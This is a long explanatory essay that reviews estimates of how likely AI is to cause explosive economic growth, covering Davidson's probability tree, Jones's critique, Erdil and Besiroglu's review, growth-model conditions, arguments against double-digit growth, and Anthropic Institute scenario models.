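In the report's conclusion, Davidson claims only that explosive growth this century is more than 10 percent likely. He multiplies a more than 30 percent chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a more than one-third chance that explosive growth follows. Both inputs are minimums, and his central estimates in the appendix are 45 and 60 percent.

Davidson didn't consider the central figure robust. He wrote that on a different day his probability might be as low as 15 percent or as high as 60. He did consider it robust that explosive, ordinary and slowing growth should each get a probability of more than 10 percent.

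Davidson's range of 15 to 60 percent makes sense only if he was unsure both whether the virtual worker would arrive by 2080 and whether explosive growth would follow. Keeping the 45 percent chance of arrival and using the conclusion's one-third chance that AI leads to explosive growth gives 16 percent. Reaching 60 percent is harder. That would require certainty of arrival by 2080 with the tree's other inputs unchanged, or a combination such as an 80 percent chance of arrival and a 75 percent chance that explosive growth follows.

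The two published numbers have caused confusion. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) gives Davidson's probability as 10 percent, which was his minimum, not his estimate. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu 2023), a review from the research group Epoch AI, makes a more consequential mistake by describing the 30 percent as conditional on the development of sufficiently advanced AI. The 30 percent is unconditional, and the conditional figure is 60 percent. A reader who made the same mistake and multiplied 30 percent by the 45 percent timeline probability would get 13.5 percent, less than half of Davidson's estimate.

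Erdil and Besiroglu also give an unconditional estimate, putting the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about 50 percent. Their definition of explosive growth is easier to meet than Davidson's, since it requires only that GWP in some year exceed its previous maximum by 30 percent. Some of the gap between their estimate and Davidson's 28 percent may therefore come from scenarios where growth is explosive for only a few years.

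### What shorter timelines change

With Davidson's other inputs held fixed, the whole tree reduces to one line:

P(explosive growth) = 0.02 + 0.58 × P(virtual worker by 2080)

A 90 percent chance of a virtual worker by 2080 gives a 54 percent chance of explosive growth. Certainty gives 60 percent, the highest result any AI timeline can produce. People who expect such AI within a few years would presumably put the chance by 2080 at 90 percent or more. The expert panel surveyed in spring 2026 implies about 70 percent by 2080, if its definition of AGI can stand in for the virtual worker, and that gives a 43 percent chance of explosive growth.

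The next table also varies the chance that explosive growth follows. The 15 percent timeline is what Davidson got from historical analogies alone.

| Chance of explosive growth if the AI arrives | 15% timeline | 45% timeline | 90% timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| 33% | 7% | 16% | 30% |
| 60% | 11% | 28% | 54% |
| 75% | 13% | 35% | 68% |

Someone who doubts that AI would transform growth and someone who is fairly sure of it could differ by about 30 points in their odds of explosive growth if both put the chance of AI arriving in time at 45 percent, and by nearly 60 points if both put it at 90 percent. Further evidence that AI is coming soon would do little to narrow that gap, because moving from 90 percent to certainty adds at most seven or eight points in any row. For forecasters with short timelines, the estimates that matter most are therefore the 80 and 75 percent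 that Davidson multiplied together, and he had barely researched the 75 percent.

The 60 percent should arguably also be higher if the AI comes early. Davidson applied it to every arrival date up to 2080, but a virtual worker in 2030 would leave seventy years for people to get around a shortage of power plants or repeal a restrictive law, while one in 2079 would leave about twenty. An early arrival should make obstacles that only delay growth matter less, but not lasting ones, such as a task that machines never learn to do.

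### Benjamin Jones's review

Open Philanthropy published eight reviews of Davidson's report. One is by Benjamin Jones, an economist who wrote a well-known paper on AI and growth with Philippe Aghion and Chad Jones. In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, he praised the report's balance and declined to give a probability, but called 30 percent growth "very unlikely".

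Jones first criticized Davidson's use of history. Davidson had argued that since growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent, another tenfold rise is conceivable. Jones replied that such ratios depend too much on the starting point. If ancient growth was 0.03 percent, growth has already risen a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite, which would make any future growth rate look plausible. The increase in percentage points depends much less on the starting point. Growth has risen by about three points, and an increase of thirty has never been observed.

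Davidson accepted some of this, but argued that the same reasoning would have misled an economist in 1600. Growth had risen by only about 0.3 percentage points by then, so 3 percent would have looked just as absurd, yet growth did rise another tenfold. He also proposed counting only growth rates that societies had sustained for several doublings of output, which excludes the tiny rates that make the ratio so large. His reply seems a fair answer to anyone who dismisses 30 percent growth out of hand. It does little to show that 30 percent is likely, because it rests on one past acceleration that we already know happened.

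Jones then noted that 30 percent growth would make people roughly a thousand times richer after 25 years, whereas American income today is only about a hundred times the level needed to avoid starvation. Doubling productivity every two and a half years would mean replacing machines and infrastructure at an unprecedented pace. Owners of the old equipment and workers with the old skills would resist, as they already do at ordinary growth rates. Jones added that most people live in countries that haven't managed to make full use of even existing technology.

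Davidson answered that much early progress had gone into supporting more people, so income alone understates that progress. He preferred to describe ten years of 30 percent growth as a century of recent progress. Jones agreed and said that everything depends on how long the growth lasts. A hundred years at 30 percent would multiply income 250 billion times, which he considered effectively a singularity. He thought a limited period, "like a decade", was more plausible.

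The event in Appendix G requires a boom of only a decade, so some of the disagreement came from Jones picturing a longer boom than the one Davidson gave a probability for. It is hard to say how much, since "more plausible" could still mean unlikely.

Davidson argued that fast growth needn't wait for new infrastructure. Some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, he noted, while average world income is about $10,000. Bringing everyone up to the higher figure in 18 years would mean 30 percent annual growth without any new inventions. Jones objected that this is a different theory, about poor countries catching up, and that bad government and conflict are among the main reasons they haven't. He saw no account of how AI would fix those problems. Davidson replied that skilled migrants to poor countries often earn nearly what they would in rich ones, so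 a shortage of skill must be part of the problem, and AI could supply skill directly. Neither addressed how a few billion expensive houses would be built, so Davidson's claim that this route needs little new infrastructure looks too optimistic.

Jones's main concern was bottlenecks. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours with a single combine, but this kind of productivity barely shows up in GDP because corn has become so cheap. Agriculture used to make up about half of the economy and now makes up a couple of percent. Similarly, the cost of computation has improved by more than 30 percent a year, yet American productivity growth has if anything slowed. Economists use the term Baumol's cost disease for this pattern, in which the things people get good at producing become cheap and spending shifts to whatever remains difficult. Jones added that automating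 a task may not be enough, since self-driving cars replace the driver but a million more of them won't get anyone across town faster.

The two of them also put numbers on this. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at half of all the tasks in the economy and can't do the rest. Jones calculated that income per person would rise by only 50 percent. Davidson got a fourfold increase. In the simplest version of the standard formula, output rises by a factor of

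(1 − s)^(1/ρ)

where s is the share of tasks that AI performs and ρ is a negative number that describes how badly more of one task's output makes up for a shortage of another's. The further ρ is below zero, the tighter the bottleneck. Davidson used −0.5, which gives four. To get Jones's 50 percent from this formula, ρ has to be about −1.7.

At 30 percent a year, a fourfold increase takes a little over five years and a 50 percent increase takes about a year and a half. To count as explosive in the tree, growth would have to continue at that rate for ten years, which amounts to an almost fourteenfold increase. A seemingly small difference in ρ greatly changes the share of tasks AI would have to perform to make that possible: about 73 percent with Davidson's value and about 99 percent with the value that matches Jones's result. Both shares would be lower if displaced workers moved into the remaining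 tasks.

Davidson expected AI to keep finding new things that people would pay for after the first gains ran out, such as radical life extension or robots for construction. He agreed that political resistance could cause long delays but didn't think it could last forever. If one region let AI automate its economy, that region would grow until others copied it or it made up most of world output. This answers the objection about politics better than the objection about bottlenecks, since a region without regulation would still have to wait for its experiments. Jones's example was an AI that needs a bigger Large Hadron Collider to test its theories.

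Jones also wrote that machine learning was nowhere close to taking over general cognitive functions. That view was common in 2021 and looks much less plausible now, but his other objections don't depend on it. In the tree, they apply mostly to the 25 percent chance of a bottleneck. Raising that chance to 75 percent, which might be nearer to Jones's view, gives a 10 percent chance of explosive growth with Davidson's original timeline and an 18 percent chance with a 90 percent timeline.

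### Davidson's later work

Davidson has since moved to the research organisation Forethought, where he has studied how fast the physical economy could grow once AI can do human work. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, an idea Davidson had already put to Jones. In the second, robot factories build more robot factories. In the third, production eventually shifts to nanotechnology. They conclude that the amount of physical labour could ultimately double in days. In a January 2026 Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and William MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings and the limits that natural resources might impose.

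This work is about speed and doesn't replace the probabilities in the tree. Someone who takes weekly doublings seriously would probably put the chance of explosive growth after AI above 60 percent. But doubling robot labour doesn't necessarily double GWP. If robots multiply while some essential task stays slow, their output could become plentiful but add little to GWP, as with Illinois corn.

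## How likely explosive growth is if AI can replace human labour

Davidson's 2021 tree puts the chance of explosive growth at 60 percent if AI that can do any remote job arrives in time. Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 review for Epoch AI is devoted to the same conditional probability. They judge explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" (33 to 66 percent) if AGI arrives. They consider any estimate below 20 percent unreasonably low if AI can do most or all tasks in the economy.

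The review's introduction gives about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth both happen, while its discussion gives even odds of explosive growth if near-complete automation happens. Both can be true because the range of odds is so wide. For example, a 60 percent chance of explosive growth given automation and an 80 percent chance of AGI this century multiply to 48 percent. The review argues only for the conditional figure, so that is the one to use in the formula.

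### Machines that pay for more machines

A company can use its profits to build a second factory, but the economy as a whole can't use its output to get more adult workers. If machines could do all the work, the economy could use its output to build more machine workers. They would produce more output, which would be used to build still more of them.

Coefficient Giving's *Catchup growth technical note* gives the simplest version of this loop, for a fully automated economy with no scarce inputs:

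g = sq − δ

Here g is the growth rate, s is the share of output that people invest, q is the yearly output from one dollar's worth of machines, and δ is the share of machines that wears out each year. If people invest 25 percent of output, q is 0.5, and 5 percent of machines wear out each year, the economy grows by 7.5 percent a year. For 30 percent growth, each dollar of machines would have to produce $1.40 a year. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, the American capital stock produces about $0.29 per dollar, so machines would have to produce about five times as much per dollar as capital does today.

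Erdil and Besiroglu think cheap AI workers could achieve that. They start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 2023 chip prices, an AI that needed the same amount of computation would cost about $15,000 per worker, far less than an average American worker produces in a year. In their model, this raises q to about 1.5, so an economy that invests 20 percent of its output grows by 30 percent a year, even if technology never improves. This leaves out depreciation. If 30 percent of the machines wore out each year, the economy would have to invest 40 percent of its output to grow as fast, which some East Asian countries have done.

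The growth rate depends heavily on the price of an AI worker. If the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the same 20 percent investment gives growth of only 6 percent. If chip prices halve every 2.5 years, the rate the review cites, it would take about eight years to make up the difference.

The $15,000 also doesn't include a robot body. Industrial robots cost around $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, people would have to invest more than 80 percent of output to reach 30 percent growth. Many jobs need no body and robots should get cheaper, but the cost of robots makes the argument much weaker for construction than for office work.

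### When growth keeps accelerating

If machines also do research, better technology makes them more productive, and the growth rate itself can rise. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, derive the condition for this. Their review of the theory appeared in revised form in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. With the letters changed slightly, and with the number of human workers held fixed, their model is

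Y ∝ A^η K^α

(dA/dt) / A ∝ A^(φ−1) K^β

Y is output, A is the level of technology and K is the stock of machines and other capital. The other four symbols are constants:

- α is capital's share in production: 1 percent more capital raises output by α percent.
- β is capital's share in research: 1 percent more capital speeds up technological progress by β percent.
- η measures how strongly technology raises output, and is usually set to 1.
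- φ measures how existing knowledge affects the search for more. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, and the same research effort produces slower and slower growth in technology.

Suppose capital grows in line with output. The first equation then makes K proportional to A^(η/(1−α)). Putting that into the second makes the growth rate of technology proportional to A raised to the power ηβ/(1−α) − (1−φ). If that power is positive, each improvement in technology speeds up the next one. Growth is therefore super-exponential when

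ηβ / (1 − α) > 1 − φ

The left side is the strength of the loop from technology to output to capital and back to technology. The right side is how quickly ideas get harder to find. A φ of −2 roughly matches an estimate that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues made for the US economy as a whole, and it makes the right side 3. With η at 1, the results are:

| Case | α | β | Left side | Greater than 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
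| Roughly today's economy | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67 | No |
| Research fully automated | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.67 | No |
| Production nearly automated | 0.9 | 0.4 | 4 | Yes |
| Both nearly automated | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | Yes |

If the two shares are equal, growth accelerates once they pass 0.75. The middle rows fit Trammell and Korinek's general finding that automating production alone would greatly speed up growth, while automating research alone might not.

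Erdil and Besiroglu get a similar threshold. They assume that machines do all the research. Growth then accelerates if doubling every input people can buy more of raises output by at least 60 percent. Most estimates for today's economy are well above that, so Erdil and Besiroglu consider the argument fairly strong.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee 30 percent growth, since growth could accelerate from 3 percent so slowly that it stays far below 30 percent for decades. Growth of 30 percent is also possible when the condition isn't met, because in the simplest loop growth can hold steady at that rate without new technology if the machines are cheap enough.

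Natural resources weaken the loop but don't necessarily stop it. In Trammell and Korinek's model of an automated economy where technology improves at a constant rate, output grows at that rate divided by the share of income that goes to natural resources. That share is now below 5 percent. At 5 percent, if technology improved by 1.5 percent a year, output would grow by 30 percent a year. If scarcity pushed the share up to 20 percent, output would grow by 7.5 percent a year with the same technological progress.

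### What a few stubborn tasks can do

The condition above assumes that no task can become a tight bottleneck. Whether that is reasonable depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If σ is 0.5 and machines become 10 percent cheaper relative to workers, firms use about 5 percent more machines per worker.

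When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the one that gets cheaper takes up a smaller share of spending, as corn and computing have. When σ is exactly 1, the shares stay the same, as the condition above assumes. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and spending shifts towards the one that gets cheaper. The ρ in Davidson's exchange with Benjamin Jones equals (σ − 1)/σ.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, explain that if machines and people are complements, adding machines can't keep an economy growing forever unless technology also makes people more productive. If machines can replace people easily enough, adding machines is sufficient. Growiec and Prettner expect growth after full automation to rise towards the historical growth rate of computing power, which they put at 20 to 30 percent a year. That would be extraordinary, but it would barely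 reach the threshold for explosive growth.

Now suppose there is one essential task that machines never learn. With σ below 1, that task eventually absorbs almost all spending, and output can grow only as fast as people get better at the task. But output may rise enormously before that happens. If machines become infinitely productive at everything else and the displaced workers move into the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of

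f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

where f is the share of tasks that still need people. The simpler formula from the exchange with Jones left out the movement of workers, so it gave smaller gains. This one gives:

| Share of tasks that still need people | ρ = −0.5 (σ = 0.67) | ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5) | ρ = −2 (σ = 0.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 times | 4 times | 2.8 times |
| 25% | 64 times | 16 times | 8 times |
| 10% | 1,000 times | 100 times | 32 times |
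| 5% | 8,000 times | 400 times | 89 times |

Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, from a review of US evidence. This corresponds to a ρ between −1.2 and −0.14. With values in that range, output would rise about 70-fold or more even if people still did a tenth of all tasks. A hundredfold rise is enough for more than 17 years of 30 percent growth, but if it took 40 years, growth would average only 12 percent.

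That evidence comes from an economy in which machines do some of the work, so it may be a poor guide to one in which they do 90 percent of it. The formula also assumes unlimited machine labour. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI workers, if the software were as efficient as the brain. The number of these chips has been doubling every ten months, and at that pace it would take about seven years to match the world's roughly 3.5 billion human workers.

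### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine reasons why AI that can replace workers might not cause explosive growth, and they estimate how likely each is to prevent it. They use "unlikely" for a chance of 10 to 33 percent and "very unlikely" for 1 to 10 percent.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Unlikely | Restrictions would have to last for decades, almost everywhere |
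| Land, energy or other inputs run short | Unlikely | Output could grow about a hundredfold first |
| Automation is slow | Unlikely | The last tasks to be automated bring the biggest gains |
| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | Unlikely | People would have to keep a large share of tasks |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Unlikely | Past errors haven't consistently been in one direction |
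| Research is harder than expected | Very unlikely | More machine workers might be enough on their own |
| People prefer goods and services from humans | Very unlikely | This covers too few tasks |
| Past technologies didn't speed up growth | Very unlikely | None of them could replace labour in general |
| Physics sets limits | Very unlikely | The limits are too far away to matter this century |

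They expect regulation to be more like nuclear arms control, which has been leaky, than like the rules that held back nuclear power. They point out that England once banned skilled workers from emigrating and machinery from being exported. Smugglers often got both out between the 1780s and the 1840s, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. This shows how hard it is to keep a valuable technology from foreigners who want it. It is weaker evidence about countries that decide not to use a technology themselves, and the history of nuclear power suggests that they can hold out for decades.

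For scarce inputs, they begin with a historical estimate. Growth has sped up by a factor of about 30 since the agricultural era, and one major bottleneck appeared along the way, when population stopped rising with output. A simple statistical rule then gives a 40 percent chance that another bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold again. They lower this to "unlikely" because the Earth has so much unused sunlight and land. A rate based on a single event is very uncertain, but the objection matters because a 40 percent chance of a bottleneck would make explosive growth at most 60 percent likely, even if the other eight objections were wrong.

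The objection about slow automation also seems stronger than its rating. In the review's example, output grows 10,000-fold at a steady rate over 80 years, or 12 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the longest plausible transition is 30 to 40 years. But even over 40 years, growth would average 26 percent a year, which is short of the threshold, so their reply depends on growth being uneven. It probably would be, because each task that people still do holds back more output as the others become cheap.

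They aren't quite consistent in how they treat unreliable AI and human preferences. They accept that unreliable AI might prevent explosive growth if people kept 25 percent of tasks and σ were one-third, but they use the same values to argue that explosive growth could happen despite human preferences. In both cases output rises eightfold, which is enough for about eight years of 30 percent growth. That meets their own definition of explosive growth, which requires only one such year, but not Davidson's, which requires more than ten.

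### From nine ratings to one probability

If the objections were independent, we could multiply together the chances that each one fails. Five are "unlikely" and four are "very unlikely", so taking the midpoint of each range gives

0.785⁵ × 0.945⁴ = 0.24

That estimate is about half the probability Erdil and Besiroglu arrive at, and only just above the 20 percent they call unreasonably low. Using the ends of the ranges gives probabilities from 9 to 57 percent.

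They don't multiply the objections' probabilities together, because they think the objections tend to succeed or fail together. If large numbers of very capable AIs are good at solving problems in general, they will find ways around many bottlenecks at once. If they aren't, automation will be slower, and governments will also have less to lose by restricting it. Several objections also depend on the same σ. When σ is low, the tasks AI can't do limit growth more, whether the obstacle is the law, AI's unreliability or consumers' tastes.

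An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, AI gets around most obstacles, so each "unlikely" objection has a 3 percent chance of succeeding and each "very unlikely" one has a 1 percent chance. In the other, the chances are 40 and 10 percent. Each objection's overall chance is the same as before, but the chance that all nine fail is now 82 percent in the first world and 5 percent in the second. The average is 44 percent. If the objections overlapped completely, so that the less likely ones succeeded only when the more likely ones did, the chance that all nine fail would be 79 percent.

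The review's even odds are therefore consistent with its ratings if there is a fair amount of correlation, but they don't follow from the ratings, because nobody has measured the correlation. Erdil and Besiroglu reach their final figure by judgement and advise against high confidence in it, partly because the models have never been tested on an economy where AI can replace human labour.

### If AI automates research first

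AI companies are already automating much of their own research, while robots still do little of the physical work in the economy. So it matters whether automated research could start explosive growth by itself.

With φ at −2, the condition above suggests that it couldn't. But that value describes the whole economy, and some fields have done much better. One measure is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. Trammell and Korinek report about one-third for the whole economy, about 5 for semiconductors and more than 1 for AI software. Once AI does the research in a field with a value above 1, progress there can keep speeding up on its own. For example, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, and they improve the software by more than enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

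In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) link such fields together. Progress in one field helps research in the others, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In one simple simulation, AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and output still approaches infinity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

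A million AI researchers can't always do a million times as much as one, because some work has to happen in order, with one experiment determining which should come next. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that the standard models ignore this. In those models, each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. The article concludes that an explosion in technology is still probable, but that the usual evidence for it is weaker than it looks.

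Trammell and Korinek describe two other ways the loop could stall. AI researchers might need data that only real economic activity can produce, in which case they would have to wait for the economy to grow. Companies might also invest less in inventions if they expected each one to become obsolete almost immediately. Even so, automated research could lead to explosive growth indirectly, by inventing the robots that automate production.

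### Weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) compares the economy to a chain limited by its weakest links. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these weak links. Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. If ρ is −1 and workers stay in their jobs, an infinite amount of software would make the country only about 2 percent richer.

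According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but he expects its effect on growth to be modest in the medium term. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, support this with data on past automation in the United States. On any given task, machine productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than worker productivity. The main benefit of automating a task therefore comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving. Over 20 years, a 3-point gap raises the machine's productivity relative to the worker's by about 80 percent.

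Their model eventually produces a growth explosion, but *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 and that the explosion might not be visible until after 2100. In a more aggressive scenario, where every technology improves as fast as computer chips have, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, according to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner.

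We can roughly quantify this disagreement with Trammell and Korinek's version of the task model. With ρ at −1 and plenty of machines, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year gives 2 percent growth. Growth of 30 percent requires automating about 12 percent of them each year, which halves the number left about every five years. In these terms, the weak-link view is that the economy won't sustain anything near that pace, even if AI companies do.

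So the weak-link argument is mostly about when explosive growth would happen. Neither Jones nor Tonetti denies that an economy with no human tasks left could grow explosively, and Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds assume AI that can do most or all of those tasks. In the first section's formula, the weak-link view belongs mainly in the AI timeline or the lag. It could make explosive growth before 2100 unlikely even if such growth were certain to happen eventually.

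### The case against double-digit growth soon

*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) makes the strongest recent case against fast growth, even though both economists expect AI's abilities to keep growing extremely fast. They argue that economic growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline, but stress that this isn't a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous. Moll has also bet money against very fast US growth.

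They accept that nothing in standard growth theory rules out double digits. A textbook model produces an explosion if automation removes labour as a bottleneck. But they argue that such models depend on five assumptions, all of which have to hold:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce, instead of shifting to human services, scarce materials or anything else that still needs people.
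3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy a lot of economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology takes off.

Multiplying the probabilities of the five assumptions gives the chance that all of them hold only if they are independent, and they clearly aren't. AI good enough to automate the whole economy could probably automate research too, and automated research would speed up the rest. If each assumption has a 70 percent chance of holding, multiplying gives 17 percent, and at 50 percent each it gives 3 percent. But suppose again that there are two equally likely worlds, and that each assumption has a 90 percent chance of holding in one and a 50 percent chance in the other. Each still has a 70 percent chance overall, but the chance that all five hold rises from 17 to 31 percent.

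Some connections between the assumptions make explosive growth less likely. More capable AI also makes cyberattacks more dangerous, and Charles Jones notes that breaking one link in a chain can do great damage. Fast automation could also leave fewer workers with money to spend, since Trammell and Korinek find that full automation would usually drive labour's share of income towards zero. Owners of capital could make up the difference by consuming or investing more, but in the models they don't necessarily do so. If the chance of avoiding serious cyber damage were only 40 percent when the other four assumptions held, and those four were independent, the chance of all five holding would be about 10 percent.

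The probability that all the assumptions hold is the product of each one's probability given that the earlier ones hold. However, the fifth assumption may not be necessary for explosive growth. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model of cheap AI workers, growth reaches 30 percent without any improvement in technology. Dropping the fifth assumption raises the original estimate from 17 percent to 24 percent.

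Moll and Imas also suggest thinking about how rich people will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. Doubling income in that time takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year, while a tenfold rise takes 16.6 percent. This is a good check on casual predictions of 30 percent growth for the whole period, which would make people about 50 times richer. It is a weaker check on predictions that fast growth starts late, because 14 years at 3.1 percent followed by one year at 30 percent also doubles income.

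Moll and Imas's conclusion conflicts less with Erdil and Besiroglu's than it seems to. Moll and Imas discuss advanced economies until about 2040 and explicitly leave 2080 and 2100 open. Erdil and Besiroglu discuss the whole world until 2100, if AGI arrives. If AGI came in 2035 and took 15 years to spread through the economy, growth could stay below 10 percent until 2041 and still pass 30 percent around 2050.

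## Scenario models that turn AI progress into growth paths

Economists who disagree about double-digit growth mostly disagree about how fast AI will spread and how much each automated task will add to output. Scenario models calculate GDP year by year under a given set of assumptions about both, and can show which assumption causes a disagreement. Estimating how likely a growth rate is also requires judging how likely the assumptions are.

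### The Anthropic Institute's model

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), models the US economy up to the start of 2030. They wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, a research group within Anthropic. Anton Korinek also co-wrote the theory review with Trammell, and Charles Jones made the weak-link argument.

Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in what people expect AI to do to the economy. Forecasts of huge growth could attract investors, and forecasts of mass unemployment could invite regulation. Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark leads the institute, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). Some of the model's starting values come from data on how people use Claude. But the paper sets out its equations and inputs, so anyone can change them. Anthropic's *What will our economic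 future look like?*, the web page that accompanies the model, also lists criticisms from outside economists who read a draft, including Moll.

In the model, AI can affect only the tasks of cognitive occupations such as management, sales and office work, which employ 62 percent of workers. Construction, cleaning and most other physical work stay out of its reach, because the model leaves out advances in robotics. Five inputs describe AI:

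- m is the share of all work tasks that AI can affect.
- d is the share of that work for which people actually use AI.
- a is the productivity gain each time they use it, in logarithms.
- ψ is the share of AI use that replaces a worker instead of helping one.
- n is the number of new human tasks that appear for each task automated.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. To a first approximation, AI raises it by 0.6 × m × d × a, where 0.6 is labour's share of income. In the middle scenario, the increase is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent.

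GDP rises by more than that because automation also makes it worthwhile to install more machines. The approximate rise in output per worker, in logarithms, is

mda + (1 − n)ψmd − 0.5ψmda − r/3

where r is the rise in the yearly cost of using capital. The first term is the saving on work done with AI. The second reflects the work that machines take over, which frees people for other jobs. The third is a deduction for weak links, with σ set at 0.5. The last term reflects the higher price of capital when everyone wants more of it. For the middle scenario the sum is 0.054 + 0.0675 − 0.020 − 0.015 = 0.0865, or about 9 percent. The full simulation, which uses exact equations and includes unemployment, gives 8.3 percent.

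Unemployment arises because wages and workers adjust slowly. When AI reduces the demand for cognitive workers, their wages fall only halfway in a year to the level that would keep everyone employed, so firms lay people off. They then have to find work in other occupations, where they are at a disadvantage. The slow wage adjustment also reduces output. In the most extreme scenario, GDP would be 37 percent above its no-AI level if wages adjusted at once, but 32 percent above it with the slower adjustment.

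AI does little to speed up innovation in the model. Research receives the same share of GDP in any given year with or without AI, so AI speeds up research only by making the economy bigger. If GDP is 5 percent higher, the growth rate of TFP from new ideas rises from 1 percent a year to at most 1.05 percent. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030 than without AI. Korinek and his coauthors think this is probably a lower bound. If AI speeds up its own development, the effect enters the model only through the productivity gain per task, which they set by hand.

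### Three scenarios for 2030

All three scenarios start from the same estimates of AI's reach and use in mid-2026. Data on Claude use from late 2025 suggest that AI affects about 14 percent of tasks. A Census Bureau survey found that 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025, but those firms use it for only some of their work, so the model starts d at 10 percent. The starting productivity gains are based on field trials and the experience of leading firms. The 2030 values are assumptions, although published ratings of which tasks AI could do guided the choice of m.

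| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
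| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |

The model economy grows by 2 percent a year without AI, and AI adds 0.4 percentage points in the modest scenario. Growth in the substantial scenario is faster than the 4.7 percent of 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. In the extreme scenario, the economy grows at a logarithmic rate of 15.4 percent, or 16.6 percent a year in ordinary terms, and doubles every four and a half years. Anthropic says this scenario would probably require self-improving AI and rapid adoption by firms.

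The range roughly covers published forecasts for this decade. The modest scenario is close to estimates by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the OECD, while the substantial one resembles forecasts that banks and consultancies made in 2023. But even in the extreme scenario, growth reaches only a little over half the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth, and the scenario covers only one country.

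The outside reviewers disagreed about whether the range is in the right place. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what is already visible in the data. More than one argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. This criticism matters most for the odds of explosive growth, because the theory behind very fast growth depends heavily on AI automating research.

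### What Americans' answers imply

Korinek's team surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 through the polling company Morning Consult to see which scenario the public's expectations resemble. The team asked when AI will match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also asked how widely people will use AI, how much time it saves, whether it will work alone or with people, and how long a displaced worker will need to find a job in a new occupation.

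The researchers converted each person's answers into inputs for the model. For someone who expects AI to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030, m is 6/8 × 0.95 × 0.62 = 0.44. The 0.95 allows for some cognitive work that people will still do in person, and 0.62 is the cognitive share of employment. If someone answers that AI halves the time a task takes, the productivity gain is ln 2, or 0.69. For automation, a task counts as 1 if AI does it alone and as one half if AI does most of it while workers check it.

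They then ran the model once for each of the 3,259 people who had answered every question about 2030. Half of these runs gave GDP growth above 5.3 percent, close to the growth in the substantial scenario. A quarter gave about 10 percent or more, and a quarter gave 3 percent or less.

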